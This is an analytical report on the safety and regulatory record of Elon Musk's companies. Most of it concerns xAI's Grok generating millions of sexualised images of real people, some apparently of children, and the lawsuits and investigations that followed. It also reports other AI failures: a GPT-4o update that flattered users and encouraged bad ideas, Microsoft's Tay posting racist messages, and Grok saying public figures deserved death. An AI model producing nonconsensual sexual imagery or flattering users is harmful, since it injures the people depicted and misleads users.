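xAI had offered a "spicy" mode for making sexual pictures and videos since the summer of 2025. In late December X made it easier to edit other people's photographs with Grok, and users began asking it to undress the people in them or put them in bikinis. New Mexico gives an example in its lawsuit, quoted in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). If a woman posts a photograph of herself or her child, a stranger can reply with a request for a "transparent bikini", and Grok publishes the result under her post.

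The most widely cited count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that X sued unsuccessfully in 2023. CCDH estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*). It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. About 65% of the sample must have been sexualised, and about 0.5%, or roughly 100 images, must have appeared to show children. With so few images of children in the sample, chance alone could make that estimate about a fifth too high or too low.

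CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised and did not check whether the people shown had consented, so its total includes some images that harmed nobody. The New York Times used a narrower category, sexualised images of women, and estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, an article on an anonymous website, gives a rate of 6,700 an hour, which would come to about 1.8 million over CCDH's 11 days. The estimates differ by more than a million images, but all of them are very large.

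In January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero", as quoted in Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). His statement doesn't contradict CCDH's figure, because a sexualised image doesn't have to show a naked person. But New Mexico alleges that Grok made child sexual abuse material, including images of real children living in the state.

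The immediate cause was a product decision. xAI promoted the "spicy" mode as a selling point, and nobody has blamed it on a rogue employee or old code.

### What former employees said about Musk's role

In February 2026 The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* described how xAI came to loosen its restrictions on sexual material. The newspaper interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people who knew Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Heise's *Media report*, a German summary, adds that two employees said Musk had been pushing to make Grok more popular since leaving his government job in May 2025. Grok was well behind ChatGPT in the app charts at the time. According to The Independent, which also summarised the Post's account, Musk told engineers to emphasise sexual features, such as AI girlfriends and explicit images,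 to keep people using the chatbot.

Two of the Post's sources said that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI's own safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with several dozen at OpenAI and other rivals. This suggests that xAI gave little importance to safety in general, though it is weak evidence of how many people were checking images, because the team worked on dangers such as cyberweapons.

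Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told the Post that he was "intimately involved" with Grok's programming and its answers. She had sued xAI over sexualised images of herself, so she had an interest in connecting him to the images.

Other former employees gave similar accounts in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, which appears to be a copy of an article in The Verge. One said that staff made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat on X that included Musk. He did not say that Musk made all of those decisions, but anyone who objected in the chat did so in front of Musk, the only person who could dismiss everyone else. There was no safety team on the new organisation chart that Musk had published. Another former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company.

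Most of these people were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms, but their accounts are consistent with one another and with the low opinion of safety teams that Musk has expressed in public.

Devin Kim, the engineer who says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, gives an account more favorable to Musk. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to test its models properly, but that co-founder Jimmy Ba ignored Musk's instructions. Kim also alleges that Ba fired him just before he was due to brief the company's leaders on AI safety.

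If that is true, some of xAI's safety failures came from a deputy who disobeyed the founder. Kim, who is suing Musk's companies, has no obvious reason to protect Musk. But his claims are about safety testing in general and end in September 2025, three months before the images. Musk could also have replaced Ba at any time. If xAI had had an outside director with real authority, that director might have heard Kim's concerns. According to the error-correction argument, this is the benefit of having a board.

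### Departures from xAI

Three people with safety-related jobs announced they were leaving xAI in the weeks before the image scandal. Intelligibberish names them as Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. None gave a reason. The same article quotes a claim that Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on content. The timing is consistent with a dispute over safety but doesn't prove one.

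xAI was also losing its co-founders. It began with 12, including Musk, and six remained after Ba and Tony Wu left in February 2026. By the end of March, everyone except Musk had reportedly left. Musk said the February departures were part of a reorganisation to help xAI work faster, and in March he said the company had not been built right the first time.

The departures left fewer people with enough standing to disagree with Musk, but they came after the images, so they cannot have caused that failure. Many people may have left because of better offers elsewhere or the large sums founders could expect from the SpaceX merger.

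### How xAI corrected the image problem

xAI took more than two weeks to impose broad restrictions. On 9 January it limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but also turned the feature into something that X sold. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal, and said that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity.

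Indonesia had already blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia had followed a day later. The Philippines blocked it later that week. All three had restored access by early February, after xAI promised better safeguards. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation on 12 January, and California had opened one too.

In early February Reuters found that, despite the restrictions, Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that those people had not consented, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok*. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

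Governments therefore deserve most of the credit for the correction. Investors put no visible pressure on xAI. The company announced its $20 billion funding round on 6 January, in the middle of the 11 days that CCDH studied. Investors had probably committed their money earlier, but none is known to have withdrawn. The scandal did not drive new users away either. Big Technology reports that daily downloads of the Grok app rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, though other features may explain part of that increase.

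This weakens the claim that ordinary shareholders would have corrected Musk if they had held more votes, since many might have welcomed the growth. It also counts against the opposite argument, that a controlling founder resists commercial pressure. If the Post's sources are right, Musk himself was pushing for more users.

### Investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, two days after announcing an investigation (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The same month, 35 attorneys general wrote to the company to ask how it would prevent such images, delete existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their pictures (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*). Arizona opened its own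 investigation, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. On 3 February, French authorities searched X's offices in Paris. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) contrasts that search with the American federal government's inaction.

Baltimore then became the largest city to sue xAI over the images, the city's lawyers told Insurance Journal (2026). In its *Complaint* (2026), the city accuses X, xAI and SpaceX of breaking its consumer protection law.

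| Case | What happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Investigation and demand to stop, January | No state lawsuit known |
| Arizona | Investigation | No state lawsuit known |
| France | Search of X's Paris offices, February | Outcome unconfirmed |
| Britain and the European Union | Formal investigations opened, January | Outcomes unconfirmed |
| Proposed class action, California | Filed in January in federal court | In September the judge refused to move the case to Texas or pause it |
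| Other private lawsuits | More than a dozen people have sued | Outcomes unconfirmed |
| Baltimore | Sued on 24 March | Outcome unconfirmed |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued in late November | Newly filed; the company denies wrongdoing |
| New Mexico | Sued on 1 December | Newly filed |

Virginia and Oregon were the first American states to sue over Grok's sexual deepfakes. Virginia alleges that SpaceX weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had already told investors in October that Virginia might sue.

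xAI blames its users. According to Gantert, it replied that people who made such images had broken its terms and worked around its safeguards. It says it quickly strengthened those safeguards and that automated systems now check every request and finished image. In July it also sued a man it accuses of using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones, as Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. xAI is less to blame if users had to defeat good safeguards to make the images, but it is hard to believe they had to for all the images in January, when many people simply typed a request in public and Grok carried it out.

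xAI is also challenging a Minnesota law that allows penalties of up to $500,000 each time someone unlawfully uses an AI tool to make a nude image of a real person. Such a law would make the company, and not only the people in the pictures, bear the cost of weak safeguards.

### New Mexico's case against Musk himself

New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as his companies. The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok tended to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, sometimes unprompted. It alleges that management dismissed or ignored the warnings. Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026) also reports an allegation that the company tried to make the model more likely to produce such material when updating it.

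No court has tested these claims, and Musk and his companies had not commented when the first reports appeared. The state would also have to show who received the warnings. A warning that reached a manager at X is weaker evidence against Musk than one he read and rejected.

According to *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026), the state is seeking a permanent ban on the practices alleged in its lawsuit, the companies' profits from them, and $5,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. The state says Grok made "dozens" of images of people in New Mexico. If a court counted each image as one violation, the penalty would be less than $500,000, a trivial sum for Musk. It could be far larger if the court also counted every resident misled about Grok's safety. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the same law. Even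 so, a ban would probably matter more to Musk than the money.

### Similar failures at other labs

Other labs have had failures comparable to Grok's, so Musk's defenders could call these the ordinary failures of a young company in a hurry. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after about 16 hours because users had taught it to post racist messages. Grok's failure in July 2025 closely resembles Tay's, and xAI's faulty update also ran for about 16 hours, although xAI had nine more years of other companies' experience to learn from.

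In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Within days of the complaints spreading, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people, and it kept the feature off for about six months. Google's two founders together hold a majority of its parent company's votes, so founder control doesn't always mean slow correction.

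The most useful comparison is with OpenAI, which updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because other tests looked good and users liked it. Having an independent board did not prevent the mistake, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, without waiting for a government to act.

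Other labs face legal action too. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of endangering children through ChatGPT and misleading their parents, Anews reports. The 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI acknowledged that other AI tools can also make nonconsensual sexual images. They thought Grok deserved "special attention" because xAI had made them so easy to create and had treated explicit content as a selling point, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

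Given these comparisons, the political failures of 2025 look fairly ordinary, except in how often they involved Musk's own views or reputation. There were exceptions to that pattern, such as when Grok told some users in February 2025 that Musk or Trump deserved the death penalty, which Musk almost certainly did not want.

The images are harder to explain as inexperience, because the Post's sources say that X's safety teams foresaw the problem and warned management. The documents in New Mexico's case could show how far up those warnings went. If Musk read the warnings and kept the feature, his control removed the only check that might have worked before governments stepped in. If the warnings never got past Ba or another manager, the failure would look more like OpenAI's, where people also had doubts before the release and the company went ahead.

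## The safety and regulatory record of Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X

xAI released its first model in November 2023, but Musk has been chief executive of SpaceX since 2002 and of Tesla since 2008. Their longer records, and those of the brain-implant company Neuralink and the social network X, can help predict how he will treat safety at xAI. His companies have generally done well when an outside body had to approve a product first and was willing to refuse. They have done worse when regulators could only investigate afterwards.

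### Tesla's driver-assistance software

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Tesla needed no permission to sell it, because American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate later and press for a recall.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. On 12 December 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla filed a recall for every model with any version of Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). An unofficial copy of the recall record, *Tesla, Inc*, gives the number of cars as just over two million. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver's attention. In a chronology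 reproduced by AutoInformed, Tesla wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but wanted to resolve the investigation.

The recall was therefore not an admission, but when NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part.

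NHTSA also called Tesla an outlier among carmakers, because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver's attention with few limits on where people could use it. Crash rates can't be compared fairly across carmakers, because most don't report how far people drive with such systems switched on, and Teslas send back crash data that many other cars do not. Rivals have had fatal crashes too, and NHTSA began investigating Ford's BlueCruise system in 2024.

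Several inquiries into Tesla were still open as of their latest known documents. Some concern Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system that also needs supervision, and others concern Tesla's driverless taxis.

| Subject | Vehicles | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the 2023 Autopilot recall worked | About 2 million | Opened April 2024; no outcome known |
| Full Self-Driving in fog, glare or dust | 3.2 million | Nine crashes under review; upgraded to a more serious stage in March 2026 |
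| Full Self-Driving and red lights | About 2.9 million | Opened October 2025; no outcome known |
| Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals | About 1,000 | Opened 3 September 2026 |
| Robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | NHTSA was deciding in October 2026 whether to investigate |

None of these is a finding against Tesla. The company says newer software would have prevented three of the nine poor-visibility crashes, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). The school-zone allegation comes from one petitioner, who supplied links to three videos, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The Cybercab inquiry best illustrates how the system works. On the day Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the car, NHTSA asked how the company had certified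 it, in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

Tesla has responded more quickly to a threat against its sales. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that the name Autopilot misled buyers, and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using the name in its Californian marketing, and the department dropped the suspension in February 2026. The case had been running for more than three years, but Tesla made the change within about two months of the threat.

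### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the electric-vehicle site Electrek.

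The jury reached its verdict after hearing both sides, but the verdict isn't final. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Tesla was still asking a federal appeals court to overturn it, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the court doesn't overturn the verdict, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

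People disagree about whether such awards make products safer. Business groups told the court that the awards could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that they give companies a reason to build better products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A single award of $243 million is unlikely to have much of either effect at Tesla, because it is slightly less than the company's average daily revenue in 2025, but dozens of similar verdicts could change its plans.

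### The 2018 settlement and what became of it

In 2018, Musk settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over a tweet that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. Under the terms that the SEC (2018) announced, he paid $20 million and stepped down as Tesla's chairman for at least three years, without admitting or denying fraud. Tesla paid another $20 million and had to appoint two independent directors and oversee his public statements about the company.

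Musk has not returned as Tesla's chairman, although his ban from the role ended in 2021. His promise to have a lawyer review certain tweets was much harder to enforce, because somebody has to read and dispute each tweet, while outsiders can easily check who chairs a company. In February 2019 the SEC asked a court to hold him in contempt over a tweet about car production that no lawyer had approved. The two sides then agreed on a more precise list of subjects that needed review. Musk later tried to cancel the review requirement, but the courts refused, and in April 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

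Musk's second settlement with the SEC cost him far less. The agency accused him of disclosing his first large purchase of Twitter shares 11 days late in 2022, and of saving $150 million at other investors' expense. In 2026 a trust in his name agreed to pay $1.5 million, again without admitting wrongdoing (*Elon Musk settles SEC lawsuit over Twitter disclosures, $1.5 million fine imposed*, The Spokesman-Review). The penalty is reportedly the largest ever for that violation, but it is 1% of the alleged gain. Relative to Musk's wealth, which Forbes put at about $790 billion, it is equivalent to a $1.90 fine for someone with $1 million. A federal judge approved the deal in July despite what she considered red flags (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’*).

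A jury found in 2023 that Musk was not liable to Tesla's shareholders for the 2018 tweets. Another jury found in March 2026 that he had defrauded Twitter's shareholders while trying to renegotiate or back out of his purchase of the company, and he is trying to overturn that verdict.

### SpaceX's launch licences

A private company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket from the United States. On 9 December 2020 SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket from Texas after the FAA had refused to waive a limit on the risk to the public from a blast wave. The prototype exploded on landing and hurt nobody. The FAA found that SpaceX had violated its licence. It did not fine the company, but it held up the next launch until SpaceX had investigated and made changes.

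In September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two launches in 2023. It alleged that SpaceX had used a new control room and skipped a required readiness check without approval, and had later fuelled a rocket from an unapproved storage site. The proposed penalties were $350,000 for the first launch and $283,009 for the second (Central Florida Public Media, 2024). Musk called the penalties "lawfare" and threatened to sue (Einhorn, 2024). The outcome is unconfirmed, so the violations remain allegations.

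Axios puts SpaceX's 2025 revenue, including xAI and X, at $18.67 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $633,009, the fine proposed against it, about every 18 minutes. Boeing's case suggests that fines this small relative to revenue are normal in aviation. The FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, the legal maximum, for safety violations, some of them related to the panel that blew off an airliner in January 2024. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing paid. The fine was almost exactly the same share of Boeing's 2025 revenue as the proposed fine was of SpaceX's. Boeing has no controlling founder, so serious lapses and trivial fines are not limited to founder-run companies.

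The FAA has more power over SpaceX when it withholds permission to fly. After a Starship booster failed on its return in May 2026, the FAA required an investigation before the next launch (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026). It closed its review on 13 July, 52 days after the flight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026).

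But the FAA can also approve too much. It predicted that Starship would cause only "minor or minimal" disruption to air traffic, but Starships exploded over busy air routes in January and March 2025. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) describes an airliner with 283 passengers that was so low on fuel that its pilot declared an emergency and crossed a debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA did not suspend the Starship licence.

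### SpaceX's flights with astronauts

Before SpaceX could fly astronauts, it had to satisfy NASA, a more demanding body. NASA was paying for the flights, its own staff would be on board, and it would not certify the Dragon capsule until SpaceX had demonstrated it in stages. SpaceX flew a capsule without a crew to the International Space Station in March 2019. A capsule exploded during a ground test that April with nobody inside, and SpaceX redesigned the faulty part before anyone flew. It tested the escape system in flight in January 2020 and carried two astronauts that May.

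By early 2026 SpaceX had flown about 20 crewed missions without a death. This is a good record but a short one. NASA's Space Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, and a spacecraft with the same loss rate would have a 74% chance of completing 20 flights without losing a crew.

Falcon 9, the rocket that carries Dragon, has flown more than 500 times. On two of those flights, it broke up or failed to deliver its payload to a usable orbit. United Launch Alliance's Atlas V has flown more than 100 times without such a loss, but a rocket with Falcon 9's failure rate would have about a two in three chance of flying that many times without one. These figures therefore aren't enough to tell whether either rocket is safer.

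SpaceX's engineers deserve much of the credit for its success, which NASA's oversight cannot fully explain. Boeing built its Starliner capsule under the same NASA programme, but Starliner's thrusters malfunctioned on its first crewed flight in 2024, and NASA decided to bring the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule.

### Injuries to SpaceX's workers

SpaceX did much worse at protecting its workers. In November 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries since 2014, including crushed limbs and amputations. One worker had died. Current and former employees blamed the rush to meet Musk's goals. Federal and California workplace regulators had fined SpaceX a total of $50,836 for that death and seven serious accidents.

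Reuters calculated from SpaceX's own reports that its Starship site in Texas had 5.9 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with 0.8 for the space industry. The type of work explains only part of the difference. The Texas site was still under construction, while many people in the space industry work in offices or finished factories, but the American construction industry had only about 2.3 injuries per 100 workers that year.

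### Neuralink

Neuralink makes an implant that lets paralysed people control a computer with their brain signals. It needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test the implant in people. Reuters reported that the FDA rejected Neuralink's first application in early 2022 and raised dozens of concerns. These included the implant's lithium battery, the chance that its tiny wires would move inside the brain, and the difficulty of removing the implant without damaging tissue.

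The FDA approved a human trial of Neuralink's brain implant in May 2023, and the first patient received one in January 2024. Within weeks, most of the implant's wires pulled out of his brain, although Neuralink restored much of the lost function by changing the software. Reuters reported that both Neuralink and the FDA had known about the problem from animal tests. Approval had not removed the risk. However, by early 2026 Neuralink had implanted the device in about 20 people, with no publicly known deaths from it.

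In December 2022, Reuters reported that Neuralink employees alleged that pressure from Musk to work faster had led to botched experiments and needless animal deaths. It also reported that the company had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018. That total isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because researchers often kill animals at the end of this kind of study.

The official findings have been much milder than the employees' accounts. Department of Agriculture inspectors found only one violation of animal-welfare rules, from 2019, which Neuralink had reported itself. The department's inspector general opened a separate investigation, whose result is not public. In June 2023, FDA inspectors found faults in record-keeping and quality control at the company's animal laboratory, and the Transportation Department later fined Neuralink $2,480 for breaking rules on hazardous materials. These findings neither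 confirm nor rule out what the employees said about haste, since an experiment can be careless without breaking animal-welfare law.

### X's privacy order and European fine

X is subject to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. In May 2022 the company, then called Twitter, paid $150 million to settle charges that it had misled users about how it used their data (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *FTC Looks For Input On X Petition To Set Aside Privacy Order*). Musk bought the company five months later, so the original offence should not count against him.

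In late 2022, while Twitter was under a binding FTC order, Musk told staff to give outside journalists broad access to the company's internal systems. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, wrote in 2024 that long-serving security employees had stepped in to limit the access and protect users' data. Musk could have dismissed these employees, but they had the order to point to.

X asked the FTC on 15 May 2026 to cancel or shorten the order, according to *EFF and Allies* (Budington, 2026), which opposes the request. X argued that everyone responsible for the old failures had left, that the order cost it millions of dollars, and that ending it was critical to American leadership in AI, according to a summary in National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Comment on X Corp. Petition* (2026). Twelve states support X, while privacy groups want the order to stay (MediaPost, *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed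 Responses*, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the FTC has decided.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms. Proto Thema's *To Χ ασκεί έφεση κατά του προστίμου των 120 εκατομμυρίων ευρώ*, a Greek report, lists three breaches: X sold its blue verification mark without properly checking who was buying it, kept an inadequate public record of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. These breaches took place under Musk, and selling the mark to anyone who paid was his own policy.

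X appealed in February 2026, arguing that the Commission had violated its rights of defence. One of X's legal backers says Musk is also personally liable for the fine, in a statement carried in LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk's X challenges EU over €120 million fine*. In September the American government asked the court to let it join the case on X's side, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). The Commission's findings stand unless the court overturns them. The fine is about $136 million, or 0.7% of SpaceX's combined revenue in 2025.

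### xAI's gas turbines

xAI's own conduct over its power supply resembles SpaceX's with its unapproved launch facilities. The company wanted electricity for its Memphis data centres sooner than the grid could supply it, so it brought in gas turbines. At the first data centre, Colossus 1, it ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP said had no permits, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

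The local health department issued those permits in July 2025. In August xAI began installing turbines without permits for its second data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator had told the company it needed no permit because the turbines were temporary and sat on trailers, which made them "mobile". But the federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite position in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

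xAI kept adding turbines after that. There were at least 27 when the NAACP sued in April 2026, and 59 in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. By October there were 69. The state normally lets such turbines run for up to 12 months, but it gave xAI another five months for some of them because the permanent ones were late, as Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports.

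On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case but refused its request to dismiss it. On October 30, she rejected xAI's own request to dismiss and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She had not yet ruled on whether to order xAI to stop using the turbines while the case continues, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

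The second ruling removes xAI's main defence, but it isn't a final judgment that the company broke the law. The pollution figures are also still allegations, and they are estimates of potential emissions, not measurements. The complaint estimates that the original 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and later estimates for the enlarged plant exceed 5,000 tons.

In August xAI promised to replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted power plant, which could take at least a year. Waiting for permits at the start would have been expensive. Federal law allows penalties of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum, xAI would owe about $8.6 million a day. Under its contract, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or about $41 million a day. A company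 comparing those sums would have little financial reason to wait, especially since courts rarely impose the maximum.

### Approval, publicity and penalties

Musk's companies do better in some areas than in others, possibly depending on whether they need approval before acting, whether outsiders can see a failure, and how damaging a failure would be.

| Activity | Who had to approve it | Could outsiders see failures? | Main cost of failure | Result |
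|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon flights with crew | NASA | Yes | Losing NASA's business | No deaths in about 20 flights |
| Neuralink's implants | FDA | Partly | Losing permission to continue | No known deaths in about 20 patients |
| Starship tests | FAA | Yes | Weeks or months without flying | Debris over air routes; no known injuries to the public |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Nobody | Partly | Software recall; $243 million, under appeal | At least 13 fatal crashes linked to foreseeable misuse |
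| SpaceX's workplaces | Nobody | Rarely | $50,836 in fines by late 2023 | Injury rates far above the industry's |
| xAI's turbines | Disputed | Yes | Undecided | 69 turbines by October 2026 |

Publicity is the weakest of these explanations. Starship's explosions were highly visible, yet the second one over air routes came only seven weeks after the first. xAI added more turbines even though the existing ones were in plain sight. Visibility may still have helped indirectly by giving regulators, journalists and courts something to act on.

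Large penalties may well work, but these cases provide little evidence either way because almost every fine was trivial for the company or for Musk. California's threat to stop Tesla's sales came closest to a large penalty, and Tesla complied.

Prior approval is the explanation that fits the results best. NASA could refuse SpaceX something it badly wanted, and the FDA could do the same to Neuralink, as it did at first. Approval was less effective at the FAA. SpaceX launched in December 2020 without the waiver it had asked for and paid no fine, and the agency later let Starship fly over busy air routes. The approving agency therefore needs to be willing to refuse and able to punish a company that goes ahead anyway.

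Some of the good results might have happened without NASA or the FDA. Governments usually require approval for activities that could obviously kill someone, and a company has its own reasons to be careful with astronauts and brain surgery. The cases are also few and very different, so they suggest a cause but don't prove it.

### How far the record applies to AI

Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX and bought nearly all of Twitter, but he has held only a large minority of Tesla's shares. Tesla's record is not noticeably better than SpaceX's, though it should be if his voting control caused the problems. The record is therefore better evidence about Musk, and about how much his boards defer to him, than about founder control in general.

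The companies' safety records also depend on people other than Musk. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has run its daily operations since 2008, and the company worked with NASA for years before it flew anyone. All of Musk's co-founders at xAI have left, and the company is not known to have anyone of Shotwell's standing. SpaceX's success in flying astronauts may therefore be a poor guide to how Musk would run an AI lab, even if a regulator had to approve its models.

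The public record may also be unfair to Musk. Journalists investigate his companies more closely than most, and some officials have let politics influence them. In April 2026 the California Coastal Commission apologised for "improper" remarks its members made about his political beliefs while considering SpaceX's launches, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk gets an apology from California regulators* (2026). Counting lawsuits and newspaper stories would therefore exaggerate his companies' faults, but NHTSA's crash analysis and SpaceX's own injury reports are harder to dismiss as biased.

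The record could also be too favourable, particularly since 2025. Early that year Musk led a government cost-cutting effort that dismissed staff at agencies regulating his companies, including FDA employees who reviewed Neuralink's work. The federal government has since sided with him on the turbines and the European fine. If agencies now bring fewer cases against him, that won't be good evidence that his companies have become safer.

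The consequences of failure also differ between industries. SpaceX expects to destroy some test rockets and learns from them, and it can clear people from the launch site beforehand. When a chatbot fails, its users are already exposed. Among Musk's products, Autopilot is the most similar to a chatbot, since Tesla released it to ordinary customers without outside approval and corrected it later with a software update. xAI dealt with Grok's sexualised images in much the same way.

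On that comparison, xAI would probably keep releasing models early and tighten safeguards only after outsiders complain. The safety report it published the day it released Grok 4.6 doesn't fit this prediction. No regulator is known to have demanded the report, although a new California law on frontier AI already applied to xAI.

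## Research on risk-taking in founder-led and controlled companies

Economists and management researchers have studied risk-taking at thousands of companies besides Elon Musk's, but not at AI labs. They have fairly good evidence that results vary more at founder-led companies than at others, for better and for worse. They have less evidence about harm to the public, and some of it suggests that companies with a controlling owner do less harm.

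### Two kinds of risk

A company takes financial risk when its profits or share price could turn out much better or much worse than expected. It harms outsiders when customers, workers or neighbours suffer losses or injuries that its owners don't. A company can do either without the other. A film studio has very uncertain profits but rarely injures anyone, while a coal-fired power station can earn a steady income and pollute the air every day.

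Researchers usually measure financial risk as volatility, meaning how far profits or share returns typically are from their average. Volatility includes above-average results as well as below-average ones, so economists often welcome it as a sign that companies are trying new things. A finding that founders take more risk is therefore not necessarily a criticism of them.

### Owners with most of their wealth in one company

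An owner's other investments affect how much risk he wants a company to take. Suppose his whole €100 million fortune is in one company, which is considering a project with an even chance of gaining €40 million or losing €30 million. The project makes €5 million on average. But if halving his fortune would hurt him as much as doubling it would please him, an even chance of ending up with €140 million or €70 million is worth the same to him as a certain €99 million or so (the square root of 140 × 70). That is less than he already has, so he turns the project down.

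If he instead owned a tenth of ten such companies, the project would leave him with either €104 million or €97 million. He would value that gamble at about €100.4 million, so he would approve the project. His attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but he is willing to let a company take more risk when his money is spread across several.

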